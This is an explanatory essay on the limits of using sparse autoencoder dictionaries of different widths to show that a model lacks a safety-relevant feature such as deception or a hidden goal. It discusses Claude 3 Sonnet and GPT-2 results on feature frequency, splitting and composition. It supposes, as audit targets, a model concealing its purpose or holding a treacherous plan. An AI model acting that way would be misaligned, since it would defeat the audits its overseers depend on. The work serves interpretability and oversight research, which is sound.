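# Can a search across many dictionary widths show that a safety-relevant feature is absent from a neural network?

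## Dictionary width and what a failed feature search claims

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into a long list of separate parts, called a dictionary. Each entry, or latent, ideally responds to one thing that a person can recognise, such as French text, the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code. Safety researchers care about latents because some respond to lying or flattery. An auditor who wants to know whether a model has a concept of deception can look for a deception latent in a dictionary for that model. If she finds none, she could claim anything from "this dictionary has no such entry" to the much stronger "this model has no such concept". The gap between those claims depends partly on the dictionary's width, which is the number of entries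 it has and is chosen before training.

### Features, directions and superposition

When a language model processes a token (a word or a piece of one), each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. We can treat this list as a vector $\mathbf{x}$, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers. Much work on the insides of models assumes that a model stores a property of the text, such as "this is Arabic script", as a direction in that space. A property that the model represents is a feature, and the further $\mathbf{x}$ extends along its direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this assumption is not trivial. They consider three working definitions of "feature" and adopt one tentatively.

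In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. An exhaustive search therefore can't just check each neuron in turn, as it could if every feature had its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored extra ones on overlapping directions, which caused some interference. Rare features seldom occur together, so the interference is low.

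Superposition also removes the natural stopping point of a search, because subtracting one feature's direction also removes parts of other features whose directions overlap with it. Without superposition, one could find and subtract directions one at a time and stop when nothing remained.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE approximates $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large stock. The encoder first turns the activations into $m$ numbers, one for each latent:

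$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, m$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent is either off or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activations from the latents' directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ and a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

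Training adjusts all of these weights to make the following loss small on average over a great many tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. The directions $\mathbf{d}_i$ have length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $\mathbf{d}_i$ to compensate. Newer designs change the activation function or the penalty but keep the same overall structure.

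In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) say they would like every feature of the network to have a latent with approximately the same direction. The auditor needs exactly this property, but the loss doesn't guarantee it. The loss is an average over tokens, so giving a latent to a feature that is present on one token in ten million barely changes it. Safety-relevant features may well be that rare; Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe safety as a low-frequency domain for this kind of work.

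The reconstruction is also never perfect. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations of one layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with their SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose from 25 to 40. The model evidently used information that the dictionary had not captured.

### Width, L0 and dead latents

A dictionary's width is its number of latents, $m$. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a one-layer model. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* on three dictionaries, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, that they had trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models.

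L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, and it need not grow with width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, with the same sparsity penalty. L0 stayed between 35 and 44, so the wider dictionaries had more latents available but used about as many per token. L0 depends heavily on $\lambda$. Cunningham and colleagues varied $\lambda$ and found a smooth tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy, with no kink to mark a best setting, which they read as some evidence that no single decomposition is correct. An auditor who searches many widths at one value of $\lambda$ therefore leaves out the dictionaries that other values would produce.

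Nominal width can also overstate a dictionary's usable size, because some latents end up dead, meaning they never activate. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it didn't activate over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of the latents were dead in the narrowest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the widest. The widest therefore had only about 12 million alive latents, about 11 times as many as the narrowest, although it was nominally 32 times as wide. Some training techniques help somewhat. For example, Bricken and colleagues periodically reset dead latents so that they pointed at data the SAE was reconstructing badly.

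A latent that activates once in a hundred million tokens would probably not activate in a sample of ten million, so the test for deadness would count it as dead. This doesn't matter for most purposes, but it might matter a lot in an audit for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

### How one latent became three

Base64 is a scheme for writing arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols. In their dictionary of 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent for it, which seemed to activate on every token of a base64 string. At 4,096 latents there were three, which between them covered the same ground:

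- one preferred letters in base64 strings;
- one preferred digits;
- one had no obvious rule, until the researchers noticed that its favourite strings decoded into readable (ASCII) text. The first clue was a token that encodes six spaces in a row.

At 16,384 latents there were many more. This replacement of a broad latent by several narrower ones is feature splitting.

A search can fail because the dictionary is too narrow or because it is too wide, depending on how specific the auditor's target is. Suppose one auditor wants to know whether the model distinguishes base64 that hides readable text from other base64. She searches the 512-latent dictionary and finds nothing, although the model does distinguish them. A second auditor wants a latent that activates on base64 in general. She searches the 4,096-latent dictionary, finds only latents that each miss some base64, and may also report a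 failure.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", which narrower dictionaries represent more coarsely. If they are right, a search that finds nothing should be repeated with a wider dictionary. Leask and colleagues dispute the conjecture. They agree that narrow dictionaries miss things (their 1,536-latent dictionary had a latent for the phrase "make sure" with no counterpart in the 768-latent one), but they conclude that no single width yields a complete list of indivisible features. Wide dictionaries can also merge independent concepts into one latent, such as "blue square" (composition), or contain a general latent that fails to activate on cases that a more specific one covers (absorption).

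### Enumerative safety

Elhage and colleagues wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and they thought the most promising tool was a complete list of the model's features. Such a list would make it possible to support claims about every feature in the model, such as "no feature does X". Cunningham and colleagues credit them with the idea and call it enumerative safety, which means explaining a model's computations through a complete list of its features and thereby guaranteeing that the model will not behave dangerously.

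Behavioural testing cannot easily deliver that guarantee. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, notes that machine learning normally considers average behaviour over a known distribution of inputs, whereas safety concerns the worst case, on inputs that may be unlike any in the test set. A complete set of features would at least give researchers something to enumerate over. He also calls the idea vague and highly speculative, which seems fair.

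Elhage and colleagues caution that any model that represents the world well should have features for deception, because people constantly deceive one another and write about it. It would therefore be more useful for an auditor to show that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits than to show that the model has no such feature. Circuits are groups of connected features that carry out particular computations. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying.

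If the model can explain what a lie is, but the auditor has found no latent for deception in any sense, the most likely explanation is that her search is broken. An empty result is informative only for a narrower target, such as "the model is now concealing information from this user". Small dictionaries are least likely to have separate latents for such narrow targets.

### The parts of a null search

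A null search is a search of one or more dictionaries that finds no latent matching the target concept. Its result depends on three choices, and a report that omits any of them is hard to interpret.

The auditor first chooses the dictionaries, and their layer matters as well as their width. Templeton and colleagues trained all three of theirs on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, so searching those dictionaries gives her no direct evidence about features that exist only near the input or the output.

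34 million latents are too many to read by hand, so Templeton and colleagues used prompts to find candidates. They fed the model a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five latents most active on the final token, and had Claude write a description of each for a person to judge. This takes little work, but the person never sees a latent that ranks sixth or that activates one token earlier.

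Another way is to search text labels that a language model has written for every latent in advance. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, GPT-4 wrote each label from five passages that strongly activated the latent. GPT-3.5 then used the label to predict the latent's activations on ten other passages, and the label's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Scores for the first five latents in one dictionary ranged from 0.57 down to −0.11, so some labels were close to useless, and their mistakes carry over into a keyword search. A worse problem for an auditor is that the procedure skipped any latent that activated on fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments, which left those latents with no label for a keyword search to find. Weng and colleagues add that detailed explanations are prohibitively expensive, and that it is hard to identify which SAEs are likely to contain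 fine-grained safety latents.

The auditor can also run labelled texts with and without the concept through the model, and rank every latent by how well it separates the two groups. This tests every latent, but the ranking depends on the data. If all the examples of deception come from crime novels, many of the top-ranked latents may represent crime novels rather than deception.

Last, she needs a match criterion, the test a candidate must pass to count as a latent for the concept. Templeton and colleagues accepted a latent if the concept, or some subset of it, was the most important part of the latent's description. For Feynman, a description that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists did not count, but one that added "especially Richard Feynman" just barely did. Because subsets count, the base64 latent that prefers letters could pass as a base64 latent. If a match had to activate on all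 base64, that latent would fail, and the same search of the same dictionary would give a null result.

A strict criterion does not make a search less likely to miss features. The essay *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* distinguishes the probability that a concept is present given that its latent activates from the probability that an SAE finds a feature given that the feature is important. Templeton and colleagues measured the first, which they called specificity, but drawing a conclusion from a failed search requires the second.

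### Three claims of absence

With those choices fixed, the auditor could write any of three things:

1. No latent in this dictionary matches the concept.
2. No latent at any searched width matches the concept.
3. The model does not represent the concept.

Claim 1 is about a finite set of latents, so in principle she could establish it by checking every one. In practice, a search by prompts checks a handful, so she has shown only that no candidate matched, which is a weaker claim.

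Claim 2 covers more dictionaries than claim 1, and it is not equivalent to claim 1 applied to the widest of them, because a feature found in a narrower dictionary may not turn up in a wider one. The essay's author took 22 safety-relevant latents that Templeton and colleagues had listed from their 1-million-latent dictionary, looked for related latents in the 34-million-latent dictionary, and found them for only 7. This is one reader's hand tally, and each of the 15 misses is itself a failed search, open to the same doubts. Still, it is a reason to keep the narrower dictionaries in the search. Claim 2 is also limited to the widths that somebody trained.

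Claim 3 is about the model, and it needs the extra premise that if the model represented the concept, some latent at some searched width would match it and the search would have found that latent. The information might instead sit in the reconstruction error or be spread over several latents. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City, even with no latent for the city itself.

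"Represent" is also ambiguous, which matters if one tries to settle claim 3 with a probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect a named concept. Olah describes a layer in an image model that has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, just before the layer where a detector for dog heads appears. A probe on the earlier layer will find a "dog detector", because those parts predict dog heads very well. The earlier layer represents dogs if that means the information can be recovered, but arguably not if it means dogs have a feature of their own. An auditor worried about deception probably has to care about both readings, since later layers can assemble the concept from its parts. Her dictionary search gives direct evidence only about the second, because an SAE with good latents for snouts, fur and eyes could reconstruct that layer well without a latent for dogs.

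## Claude 3 Sonnet: concepts missing from a 34-million-latent dictionary

An auditor can run a positive control by testing a search method on a concept she already knows the model has. If the search misses that concept, its failure to find a deception feature is only weak evidence that the model lacks one. Templeton and colleagues came close to running such a test in their study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic published in 2024 and posted again as a preprint in May 2026. They checked how completely their three dictionaries covered families of concepts, including the boroughs of London. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every borough and name tens of streets in many of them. But even in the widest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. London has 32, so roughly 13 had no latent that the search could find.

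### How the search worked

Templeton and colleagues searched for latents representing boroughs the same way they did for Richard Feynman. They gave the model a prompt that named the concept, and a person judged Claude's explanations of the five latents most active on the final token.

Checking only the five most active latents can miss a feature that the dictionary contains. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent in the widest dictionary was one for the bridge itself. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases involving "Golden Gate", to "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu. These are all relevant to the phrase. If five such latents had been more active than the bridge's own, the person judging would not have seen it and would have counted the bridge as missing.

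Another experiment in the same study shows that an important latent can rank low by activation. Templeton and colleagues gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", to which the answer is Sacramento. They switched off each active latent in turn to measure its effect on that answer. The five with the largest effects included latents for California and for the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team. Ranked by activation across the prompt, the Lakers latent came 70th and the California latent 97th. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and the prompt only implies California, whereas the borough prompts named the borough. A hidden goal is more like California in this respect, since prompts are unlikely to name it.

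The missing 40% could have several causes. The dictionary may have no latent for a borough such as Hackney, or it may have one that ranked too low or got a bad explanation. Or the model's middle layer, the only one these dictionaries cover, may not represent each borough separately, even though the model can produce all the names by the time it answers. Templeton and colleagues favour the first explanation. They think the model contains many more features than they found, and that larger dictionaries might extract them. The reconstructions were only guaranteed to explain 65% of the variance in the activations, which left room for more features. The cause matters less to an auditor than the miss rate, which would be about two in five for the same search on concepts like these.

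### San Francisco and earthquakes

Wider dictionaries can include concepts that narrower ones miss. Templeton and colleagues also compared the dictionaries by looking at latents whose directions were close to that of the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The narrowest dictionary had a San Francisco latent, which split into more specific latents, two in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the 34-million one. The two wider dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents nearby. The narrowest had no counterpart, and even its nearest latents seemed unrelated to earthquakes.

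The narrowest dictionary was already wide enough to capture San Francisco, and the wider ones added detail. For earthquakes, a search of the narrowest dictionary alone would probably have found nothing, but it would have been wrong to conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet had no concept of an earthquake. Someone searching only the 1-million dictionary cannot tell whether the model lacks a concept or whether a wider dictionary would expose it.

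The example also shows that only some of a wider dictionary's extra latents cover new subjects. Some represented earthquakes, but others represented finer distinctions within San Francisco.

### The frequency law

Chemical elements that appeared often in the training text almost always had their own latents, while elements that appeared rarely or never did not. Templeton and colleagues then measured this relationship across elements, cities, animals and foods (fruits and vegetables), with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. They chose concepts that could be expressed by a single, fairly unambiguous word. They estimated each concept's frequency by counting how often its word appeared, with a space on either side, in a proxy for the SAE's training text. This works well enough for most words but overcounts a few, such as the metal "lead".

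For each dictionary, they looked for the frequency at which a concept becomes more than 50% likely to have a latent. This threshold was roughly the same in all four categories, and it was consistently slightly below one divided by the number of alive latents. If $m$ is the width and $\delta$ is the share of latents that are dead, we can write

$$p_{50} \approx \frac{1}{A}, \qquad A = (1 - \delta)\,m$$

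where $A$ is the number of alive latents and $p_{50}$ is a frequency per token. The true thresholds are slightly rarer than this formula gives. For the three dictionaries it works out as follows:

| Width | Dead share | Alive latents | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

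Making the dictionary 32 times wider lowers the frequency threshold by a factor of only about 11. In the 34-million-latent dictionary, a concept that comes up once in twelve million tokens, or very roughly once in a hundred novels, has about an even chance of getting its own latent.

We can also turn the formula round and ask how wide a dictionary must be to reach a concept of frequency $p$:

$$m \approx \frac{1}{(1 - \delta)\,p}$$

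Templeton and colleagues give the example of a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, which would need a dictionary with on the order of a billion alive latents. If 65% of latents still died, the dictionary's nominal width would have to be about 2.9 billion, or 85 times that of their widest. The required width may be even larger because the dead share rose with width in their three runs, although they expect better training methods to reduce it.

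The threshold is the frequency at which half of the concepts are still missing from the dictionary. The chance that a concept has a latent follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the concept's frequency, so a dictionary can lack a concept somewhat more common than the threshold and contain one somewhat rarer. The curves for the three dictionaries roughly coincide once frequency is rescaled by the number of alive latents. Using the law as a stopping rule would require choosing a point much higher on the curve than 50%.

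Other work supports the general connection between rarity and missing latents. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of SAEs on image embeddings, found that how well latents matched annotated concepts also depended on how often the concepts occurred in the data. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial features, notes that very rare features are difficult for SAEs to learn. Neither result confirms the specific formula, which is based on three dictionaries for one layer of one model.

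### The frequency of a hidden goal

To apply the law to a safety-relevant concept, the auditor needs to know how frequent the concept is. She can count occurrences of the word "boron", but no single word marks the concept "the model is concealing its purpose from the person it is talking to", and the four categories that Templeton and colleagues measured contain nothing like it. A goal might also have emerged from later training without being described anywhere in the training text. Without a value of $p$ to put into the formula, she could not predict the width at which to expect a latent.

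The SAEs' training text makes this worse because it contained none of the human-assistant conversations on which Anthropic had fine-tuned the model. A feature that is active mainly in such conversations may have been almost absent from the data that the dictionaries learned from, even if it is often active when people use the model.

However, several latents activated robustly on conversations in that format, although the SAEs had not been trained on any. Latents learned from text alone also responded to images, and a latent for security vulnerabilities activated on both abstract discussion of them and vulnerable code. Templeton and colleagues hope that if the training text includes abstract discussion of a safety concern, the dictionary will also have latents that activate on specific instances of it. For treachery, the relevant frequency would then be how often the text discusses treachery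 in general, which is a common subject in novels and history books.

This seems plausible for broad concepts. The widest dictionary contained latents for people deceiving others and for biding one's time before acting. But a latent that activates on every story about a patient traitor wouldn't show whether this model has a plan of its own. An auditor with a narrower target learns less from how often the general theme appears.

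It is also unclear whether the law depends on a concept's frequency in the SAE's training data or in the model's. Templeton and colleagues couldn't separate the two because they trained the SAEs on a data mixture very similar to Claude 3 Sonnet's. If the SAE's data drives the effect, an auditor can make a rare concept easier to find by training a new SAE on text full of it. If the model's data drives it, perhaps because the model represents rare concepts less distinctly, this would help much less.

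Data also limits the search in another way. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE must see a feature some fixed number of times to learn it, the data needed to learn $N$ features is proportional to $N$. Training compute grows with the product of width and data, so on this assumption a dictionary ten times wider would take about a hundred times as much compute to train.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers three language models and four SAE designs, suggests that a researcher could stop training an SAE too early if she stops when its overall performance levels off. With extra data, individual latents kept becoming substantially more reproducible across training runs, while measures of the SAE as a whole responded differently. The particular latent she needs could therefore still be unreliable after the dictionary's overall scores have leveled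 off.

### Concepts spread over several latents

Even if a perfect search found that the London borough of Hackney has no latent of its own, several broader latents might together specify it, such as those for London, for a part of the city and for local government. Templeton and colleagues give New York City as an example of a concept specified this way.

Searching for combinations of latents is far harder than searching for single latents, because about 12 million alive latents form roughly 70 trillion pairs and far more triples. Chance matches also become more of a problem as the number of candidates grows. A larger dictionary can score better simply by being larger, so the image study mentioned above, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, subtracts the matching score of an untrained SAE even for single latents.

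Not every concept can be identified by a combination of latents. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes tests, on embeddings of images and reviews, of how well requiring several latents to be active at once picked out a concept. Each added requirement can exclude right examples as well as wrong ones. In very sparse SAEs, accuracy typically fell as more latents were required, because each latent covered a different part of the concept and few examples activated them all. At intermediate sparsity, accuracy rose and then fell, and in denser SAEs it rose slowly. Wider SAEs supplied more candidate latents, but whether these combined usefully depended on their directions and on how often they were active together.

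The borough search covered only single latents, so even a complete version would leave open whether the model represents the missing boroughs through combinations of latents. This is a serious gap for claim 3, that the model does not represent the concept at all.

### Why more latents may not mean more features

San Francisco's eleven latents suggest that additional alive latents do not always go to the next rarest concept, despite the impression the frequency law can give. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) offers a mathematical model of how an SAE divides its latents among features, and of how this could go badly wrong.

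Feature manifolds are features that take up more than one dimension and whose values form a curve or surface. The days of the week are a standard example. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days in a cycle, and they find other curved arrangements for colours, temperatures and ages.

The model treats SAE training as a problem of allocating a fixed number of latents. Let $p_i$ be the share of tokens on which feature $i$ is present, $n_i$ the number of latents the SAE devotes to it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss that remains on that feature. The SAE's training then amounts to

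$$\text{minimise } \sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $N$ is the total number of latents. To get this simple form, Michaud and colleagues assume that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy directions at right angles to each other. They acknowledge that real networks violate both assumptions.

In the easiest case, every feature is an on-or-off direction, so one latent removes nearly all of the loss on a feature and a second removes no more. The best allocation of $N$ latents gives one to each of the $N$ most frequent features, so each additional latent captures a new feature. This matches the finding that SAEs learn concepts roughly in order of frequency.

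Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs to reconstruct points on a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as they added latents, until there were dozens. Each latent activated on a short arc, and together the arcs covered the circle. An SAE can therefore reduce its loss either by representing a new feature or by splitting one it already represents among more latents.

A made-up example shows why training might use a latent as another tile on a curved feature rather than to represent a new feature. Suppose the curved feature is present on 1% of tokens, and one more tile would reduce the loss on it by 0.01. The average reduction per token is $0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$. A latent for a new on-or-off feature that is present on one token in a million would reduce the average loss by at most 0.000001, a hundred times less. The training loss gives no extra reward for discovering a new feature,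 so the latent goes to the common one.

How often this happens depends on two rates. Michaud and colleagues suppose that feature frequencies fall with rank as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature falls with the number of latents as $L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}$. A large $\alpha$ means that frequencies drop quickly, and a small $\beta$ means that extra tiles keep helping for a long time. The best allocation gives feature $i$ a number of latents proportional to $p_i^{1/(1+\beta)}$, and the number of features discovered, $D(N)$, then grows in one of two ways:

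$$D(N) \propto N \ \text{ if } \alpha < \beta, \qquad D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}} \ \text{ if } \beta < \alpha$$

When $\alpha < \beta$, doubling the width doubles the number of features found. When $\beta < \alpha$, the exponent is below one, so the number of features found per latent shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows. For example, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so making the dictionary ten times as wide would yield only about five times as many features.

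A single curved feature can be enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues ran a numerical simulation in which the most frequent feature was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off, with $\alpha = 0.5$. When $\beta$ was much smaller than $\alpha$, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. The other roughly 97 million latents all tiled the manifold. They calculated the best allocation under the model's assumptions and did not train an SAE of that size.

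### Whether real SAEs do this

Michaud and colleagues leave the question open because they don't know how real feature frequencies are distributed or what shape real manifolds have. Their experiments with artificial manifolds show how much the shape matters. On higher-dimensional hollow spheres, where the feature is always equally strong, the loss could keep falling as latents were added, up to at least 10,000. They measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 for spheres of six to eight dimensions, which is small enough to be worrying.

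But features in real networks probably vary in strength. When Michaud and colleagues let the points lie at different distances from the centre, the benefit of extra latents stopped at about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. A two-dimensional feature would then use about four latents and leave the rest free. They consider this probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause the problem in practice.

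Their estimates of $\alpha$ are much rougher. They derive values between 0.07 and 0.34 from how neural networks improve with size, an approach they call highly speculative. They also take data from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, to suggest an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, because the activation frequencies of its latents fall with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. This looks like a mistake. Their own formula puts the slope at $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative and the tiling problem much less likely. As they note, though, the frequencies of latents may be a poor guide to those of features.

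They tried a more direct check on the same SAEs. If many latents tile one small manifold, their directions should be nearly parallel. Few were nearly parallel in SAEs for a middle layer of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Some of these SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, where 1 means exactly parallel. The researchers examined one SAE more closely, with about 262,000 latents, and found that the nearest neighbour of each such near-parallel latent was dead. Near-parallel latents were more common in an SAE for Inception-v1, an image model, but they might have been duplicates.

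This is evidence against tiling on the scale of the simulation, at least in Gemma 2, but it doesn't rule out a milder version. Bhalla and colleagues find that SAEs on real models fall between covering a manifold with a small fixed group of latents and tiling it cleanly. The SAEs split some parts more finely than necessary and represent others redundantly. Individual latents rarely reveal the overall shape, so Bhalla and colleagues recommend searching for groups of latents that tend to activate together or to exclude each other. They also tested SAEs on artificial manifolds, holding the width at 512 latents and varying only how many could be active at once. Recovery was best with about four active latents and worse with fewer or more, so an auditor who varies only the width could miss a manifold that a different sparsity setting would have captured.

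For Claude 3 Sonnet, the frequency law alone can't show whether feature discovery keeps up with dictionary width or tiling dominates. In the model of Michaud and colleagues, the frequency of the rarest feature found falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the first case and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the second. The observed threshold falls roughly as $1/N$ if $N$ counts alive latents. This fits the first case if $\alpha$ is close to zero, which is about what Zipf's law would predict (the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one). It fits the second case equally well if $\beta$ is close to zero. The 12 million alive latents in the widest dictionary could therefore correspond to nearly as many distinct features or to far fewer, so an auditor can't infer how many features a search covered from the number of latents alone.

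## GPT-2: what each of eight widths adds to the last

Templeton and colleagues showed that a wider dictionary can add both new subjects and finer divisions of old ones, but they did not measure how much of each it adds. Leask and colleagues measured both with their eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model that OpenAI released in 2019. The widths double from 768 latents to 98,304, and each dictionary was trained on layer 8's activations over 300 million tokens of text. Those activations have 768 dimensions, so the narrowest dictionary has one latent per dimension and the widest has 128.

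### Stitching one dictionary into another

Because an SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its latents, a researcher can copy a latent from one SAE, add its contribution to another SAE's sum, and check whether the total gets closer to the true activations. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. For the two narrowest dictionaries it works as follows:

1. Take one latent $j$ from the 1,536-latent dictionary, with its activation $f_j$ and its direction $\mathbf{d}_j$.
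2. Add $f_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j$ to the 768-latent dictionary's reconstruction of $\mathbf{x}$.
3. Compare the average squared error with its value before the insertion.

(The full procedure also averages the two SAEs' constant vectors, but these are nearly identical.)

If the error falls, the latent has added information that the narrower dictionary lacked, and Leask and colleagues call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the narrower dictionary probably represented the same thing already, so the reconstruction now counts it twice, and they call the latent a reconstruction latent.

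Testing every combination of insertions would take far too much computation, so they sort the latents with a shortcut. For each latent in the wider dictionary, they find the most similar direction in the narrower one:

$$s_j = \max_i \; \mathbf{d}_j \cdot \mathbf{d}_i$$

Since all the directions have length one, $s_j$ is a cosine similarity. A latent counts as novel if $s_j$ is below a threshold. For GPT-2 the threshold was 0.7, because inserting latents below 0.7 tended to reduce the error and inserting latents above it tended to increase it. For two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the threshold was 0.4. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 would therefore be novel in GPT-2 but redundant in Gemma, and anyone who applies the shortcut to a third model has to find the threshold again.

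Adding reconstruction latents only helps if the latents they duplicate are removed at the same time. Leask and colleagues link each reconstruction latent to every sufficiently similar latent in the narrower dictionary, then swap each linked group as a whole. For example, three specific base64 latents might replace one general one. They could turn each dictionary into the next in small steps, from 768 latents up to 12,288, by inserting the novel latents and then swapping the groups. The insertions raised the number of latents active on a token, while the swaps lowered it on average because the wider dictionary needs fewer active latents to represent the same material.

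### The first doubling

Of the 1,536 latents in the second dictionary, 657 (43%) had no close match among the 768 in the first. Inserting all 657 into the first dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. The second dictionary's error is 18% lower than the first's, so novel latents account for only about half of the improvement. The rest must come from better or finer versions of latents that were already there. The second dictionary's other 879 latents overlap with material that the first covered with 768.

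One of the novel latents is the "make sure" latent, whose closest matches in the narrower dictionary have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it. Leask and colleagues compared how well the two dictionaries reconstruct the activations when this latent is active and when it is not:

| Width | Error, latent inactive | Error, latent active | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.703 | 3.292 | 0.589 |
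| 1,536 | 2.225 | 2.518 | 0.293 |

Both dictionaries do worse on "make sure" than on other text, but the difference is twice as large for the dictionary without the latent. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 novel latents.

This suggests a check that an auditor could run even when she has found no latent for her target concept. If she has texts that involve the concept, she can measure whether the dictionary reconstructs them unusually badly. A large error would suggest that the dictionary is missing something about those texts, but she couldn't tell what from the error alone. She would also need a comparison, because even the dictionary that has a "make sure" latent does somewhat worse on "make sure".

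### Seven doublings

The average error fell with every doubling, by less each time:

| Width | Error | Fall from the previous width |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 0.33 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 0.26 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 0.17 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 0.13 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 0.12 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 0.07 |

The last doubling added 64 times as many latents as the first and reduced the error by about a seventh as much. The error still fell by 6% at that last step. Some of each reduction comes from finer versions of old latents, so the reductions don't measure how many new features each width adds, and their shrinking doesn't show that the dictionaries are running out of features to find.

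Even a flat error curve would be little evidence about rare features. When the "make sure" latent is active, the 768-latent dictionary's disadvantage is about 0.3 larger than on other text. If each missing concept added an extra 0.3 to the error whenever it came up, and came up once in a million tokens, it would raise the average error by 0.0000003. More than 30,000 such concepts could be missing before the average moved by 0.01, the smallest difference visible in the table, so a flattening error curve is a poor stopping rule on its own.

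### Blue squares

Composition is one way for a wider dictionary to lose a concept that a narrower one had. Leask and colleagues illustrate it with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE might learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape, so a blue square would activate only one.

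The sparsity penalty favours the second arrangement. Suppose blue and square are at right angles and each is present with strength 1. Two separate latents then have activations of 1 each, so the penalty is $2\lambda$. A single blue-square latent pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$, or 29% lower. The nine composed latents add no information that the six lacked.

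An auditor looking for a blue feature would have the same trouble as one looking for a general base64 feature, because each of the three latents that respond to blue things covers only one shape. Something similar could happen with deception if a wide dictionary had latents for lying about money and lying about health but none for lying in general.

Composition differs from feature splitting, however, in that a composed latent resembles two or more latents in the narrower dictionary that do not resemble each other. Leask and colleagues found latents in the GPT-2 dictionaries that were highly similar to several latents in a narrower dictionary, as expected from composition.

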